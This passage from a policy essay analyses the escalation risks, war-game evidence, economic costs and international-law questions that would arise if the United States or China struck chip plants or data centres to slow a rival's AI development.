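China's most direct response would be to attack the bases and ships that the strike came from. Many of the American bases within range of China are in Japan, so such an attack could bring Japan into the war. Under a 1960 understanding, the United States must consult Japan before it launches combat operations from Japanese bases for purposes other than defending Japan. If Japan refused, as it might well do, the United States could use Guam, submarines or long-range bombers instead, and China would have less reason to attack Japan.

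America's defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines concern armed attacks on the parties, so an ally could reasonably say that they do not oblige it to join a war that the United States began. China has a stronger claim to an ally's help, at least on paper, because its 1961 treaty with North Korea commits each country to assist at once if the other is attacked. Nobody knows whether Pyongyang would honour that commitment, but American planners would have to prepare for trouble in Korea as well.

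The first exchange of attacks would probably not raise the possibility of nuclear use, but the second or third would. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and losing a few factories would not threaten its government's survival. But if China began firing missiles at American bases, American commanders would want to destroy the launchers. The DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach Guam, carries either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on DF-26 units might unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear force. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that China might then fear losing its whole nuclear deterrent and consider using the weapons while it still had them.

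American analysts take this risk seriously even in a war that China started. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game about an invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). They advised the armed forces not to count on striking the mainland, because a president might refuse permission for fear of escalation with a nuclear power. A president who might hesitate to bomb Chinese ports during an invasion of Taiwan seems unlikely to bomb a chip plant in peacetime.

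### Chinese strikes on Taiwan's plants

An attack on Taiwan's plants would fit into China's existing plans. The Pentagon lists a "firepower strike", a bombardment by missiles and aircraft, among China's military options for forcing unification, along with invasion and possibly blockade. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* quotes that list. It also quotes the strategy published in late 2025, in which the United States promises to build up the capacity "to deny any attempt to seize Taiwan".

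If China bombed Taiwan's chip plants without trying to seize the island, the United States could stay out without breaking its stated policy. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats any use of force to settle Taiwan's future as a matter of "grave concern", but it does not commit the United States to fight.

Losing the plants would also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. But it would remove one reason to avoid a war there, because an American president would no longer have to worry that fighting would destroy the source of America's AI chips.

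After striking Taiwan's chip plants, China might decide to invade after all. It would already have suffered much of the harm of a war, including sanctions and the loss of Taiwanese chips for its factories, without getting the island. Taiwan could also fire back, and McKinney and Harris wanted it to aim at chip plants on the mainland, among other targets. Beijing might blame Washington for such attacks on its territory.

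Japan would be more likely to join a war that began with a Chinese strike on Taiwan than one that began with an American raid. A 2015 Japanese law lets the government use force to help an ally under attack if Japan's own survival is at risk. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could create such a situation. China's furious reaction suggests that it took her seriously.

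A raid on the plants alone would leave both sides a long way from nuclear use. The risk would grow if the raid led to an invasion and the invasion went badly, though by then the danger would have little to do with the chip plants. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), by the same American war-gamers and their colleagues, found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team's invasion was close to failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule.

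### Chinese strikes on American soil

A Chinese attack on TSMC's plants in Phoenix would bring in more allies than an attack on almost any other part of the chip supply. The North Atlantic Treaty covers its members' territory in Europe and North America, though not Guam or Hawaii, so missiles landing in Arizona would trigger Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each member decides for itself what help to give, and many European countries have little to send to the Pacific. Still, China would be in a dispute with more than thirty countries instead of one, including several it wants to keep as customers.

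The United States would almost certainly retaliate for a strike on its chip plants. No foreign state has carried out a major bombing of the American mainland, and Congress declared war the day after Japan attacked Hawaii in 1941.

Leaders might consider using nuclear weapons earlier in this case than in the other two. American satellites would detect the launch of an intercontinental missile almost immediately, about half an hour before it arrived, but nobody could be sure whether its warhead was nuclear. The Pentagon suspects that China may be developing conventional missiles with that range. If only one missile were coming, a president could wait for it to land before responding, because one warhead could not disarm the United States. A salvo large enough to wreck a group of plants would be more alarming. Even if every warhead proved to be conventional, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed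 for a nuclear response.

China would therefore have good reason to use hackers or saboteurs instead, and to do so during a war that had already begun. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) asks officials and infrastructure operators to prepare for this sort of attack. In one of its scenarios, China moves to invade Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and attacks begin on American banks, ports and the power grid. The researchers note that officials may not know at first who is responsible, or even whether the disruptions are deliberate. This doubt might delay retaliation, but it could also lead the government to blame China for an accident.

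### A risk that governments have run before

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They are writing about data centres, but making chips for phones and cars looks at least as harmless. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

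Yet they do not rule out an attack. They point out that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb them. He ordered a naval blockade instead. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American aircraft over the island and killed its pilot, but Kennedy still did not order an air strike. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also promised, in secret, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy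 later put the odds that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and even.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that a leader will knowingly run a large risk of nuclear war. But Kennedy ran that risk by refusing to back down, and he rejected an air strike that he thought would increase it. A strike would have been riskier than he knew, because the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had missed, and they might have used them against an invasion.

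Kennedy could also show the world photographs of weapons that the Soviet Union had denied placing in Cuba. A government worried about superintelligence would lack such evidence, because a photograph of a chip plant would not show that the plant was a threat. An intelligence explosion would be better evidence of danger, if anyone could prove it was happening, but by then a strike on chip plants would probably be too late. The comparison therefore supports an attack on data centres more than one on chip plants.

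By Katzke and Futerman's arithmetic, if a strike would permanently remove a 20% chance of ending up at a rival's mercy, it justifies up to a 20% risk of ruin. A delay of two and a half years is worth only 23% as much, so it justifies a risk of up to 4.6%. A ten-month delay justifies about 1.6%. A leader who judged the odds of war as Kennedy did, and who believed that most such wars would end in ruin, would put the risk far above both of these limits and should not bomb. A leader persuaded by Fearon that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power would accept even less risk.

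### When only missiles are left

Securing AI projects against hackers may have a drawback. If it keeps them out, a state determined to stop its rival by force has only sabotage and missiles left. If the rival also disperses its data centres or puts them underground, the chip plants and the power supply may be the only targets left worth hitting with missiles.

If sabotage stopped working, a government could still decide not to use its remaining options. Few people would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's chip plants, so good security might end sabotage without leading to strikes, and the race to build superhuman AI would continue.

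The most dangerous period is probably when a country is losing access to its rival's networks but still has some. RAND's 2025 "Cyber Surprise" exercises explored a situation like this. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published by Faster, Please!, describes the six sessions, in which analysts, outside experts and some former officials played the president's senior security advisers. The players learned that a Chinese AI called LING MAO was finding and fixing software vulnerabilities so quickly that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American industry and banks, and Taiwan suffered disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence suggested that Beijing was responsible but did not prove it.

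Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in power, and some thought preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation, even though they had little reliable information about what either country's AI could do.

The exercise shows that people with relevant experience can talk themselves into escalating on poor evidence. It gives weaker support for predicting preventive bombing, because the players mostly wanted covert action and somebody in the scenario had already attacked the American economy.

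Another RAND game, Breakwater, addresses preventive attacks directly. In the game, the United States and China compete to build AGI. Its designers are studying when one competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the players' tolerance of risk, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. Breakwater has therefore not yet established which events would trigger an attack, and it does not prove that states would bomb each other's AI.

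The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects most of the danger to come from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can be sure what it will do. In her chapter of a volume she wrote with colleagues, she argues that this uncertainty encourages miscalculation, and that developing AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable by shortening this period. The players in Cyber Surprise also behaved as if the uncertainty was the worst part. However, faster progress would leave less time to check a false alarm.

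### The data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the first days of the 2026 war are the best-known case of a state bombing commercial computing infrastructure. Amazon said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The company reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from putting out fires. Banks and other businesses in the region lost online services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere.

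The Iranian news agency Fars, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the attack in Bahrain was meant to reveal how such data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon sells cloud services to the American military, but this does not prove that those buildings were doing military work.

Neither the United States nor Israel is known to have retaliated separately for the attack on the data centres. Both were already bombing Iran, so nobody can tell how either would have responded to the same attack in peacetime.

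Iran was attacking American interests within its reach, not trying to slow American AI, and the large American training clusters are thousands of kilometres away. The attacks showed that a state at war may treat a commercial data centre as a fair target. They also showed that the owner can often move customers' work to another site within days, though TSMC could not move a chip plant's work in the same way.

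### What the world would lose

A government that destroyed Taiwan's plants would hurt almost every industrial economy, including its own. Estimates of the damage differ because they describe different events. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost the world's electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in May 2023 that a halt at TSMC would cost the world economy between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year, or up to about 1% of world output, for the first several years.

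Estimates for a wider conflict are larger because they include lost trade and sanctions. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and a blockade about half as much. In its war scenario, China's economy shrinks by nearly 17% in the first year and America's by nearly 7%.

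All these figures predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's quarterly revenue has roughly tripled since Haines spoke, so her estimate is probably too low today, though TSMC now makes a small share of its chips in Arizona. The higher figures also involve a lot of guesswork, because no two economies of this size have ever cut each other off.

Fear of these losses should restrain both countries before a strike, but much less afterwards. A blockade leaves the plants intact, so both sides can still gain by settling. If a strike destroys the plants, rebuilding them would take years even if the fighting stopped, so both sides would lose one strong reason to make peace.

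Other countries would have to choose a side while their factories were running out of chips, and few would care what the attacker believed about superintelligence.

### Self-defence and dual-use factories

The law would influence how those countries reacted, even if it did not stop the attacker. A preventive strike on a chip plant would fail the Caroline test and give the victim the right of self-defence that the attacker lacked. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force count as an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but a missile strike on a major factory would almost certainly qualify.

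The victim's response must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of ending the attack. If the raid is over and the attacker plans no more, the victim cannot lawfully retaliate just to punish it. But if the attacker has to return every few months to keep the plant shut, the victim can reasonably say that the attack is continuing, which strengthens its legal case for hitting the bombers' bases.

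Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression. Japan, a US ally, would therefore have a legal reason as well as a practical one to refuse to let the United States use its bases for a raid on SMIC. The Security Council is unlikely to settle the matter, because the United States and China can each veto any resolution against itself.

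Taiwan's right to self-defence under international law is disputed. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an attack on "a Member of the United Nations", which Taiwan is not, and Beijing would call a strike on the island an internal affair. Many lawyers reply that the ban on force also protects territories that have long governed themselves. The United States would probably rely on that view if it defended Taiwan, but governments that wanted to stay out could cite Beijing's position.

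A separate body of law governs which targets an army may hit once fighting has begun, regardless of which side was right to start it. Under Article 52 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a factory is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. China has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a similar definition and reads it more broadly, to include industries that sustain an enemy's war effort.

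Kremniy El passes both tests easily, because it made chips for missiles that Russia was firing at Ukraine. SMIC and TSMC are harder cases. The Pentagon has listed SMIC as a Chinese military company since 2020, and American weapons contain chips from TSMC. In a long war, either side could argue that the other's plants supplied its forces. A strike meant only to prevent superintelligence would be hard to justify under the second test, which requires a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, because the strike would delay an AI system that may never exist.

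Even if a factory passes both tests, the attacker must call off the strike if it expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Most military lawyers leave general economic harm out of that comparison. For a raid on TSMC, they would count harm to the engineers on the night shift and the houses near the plant, but hardly any of the trillion dollars a year that the rest of the world might lose.
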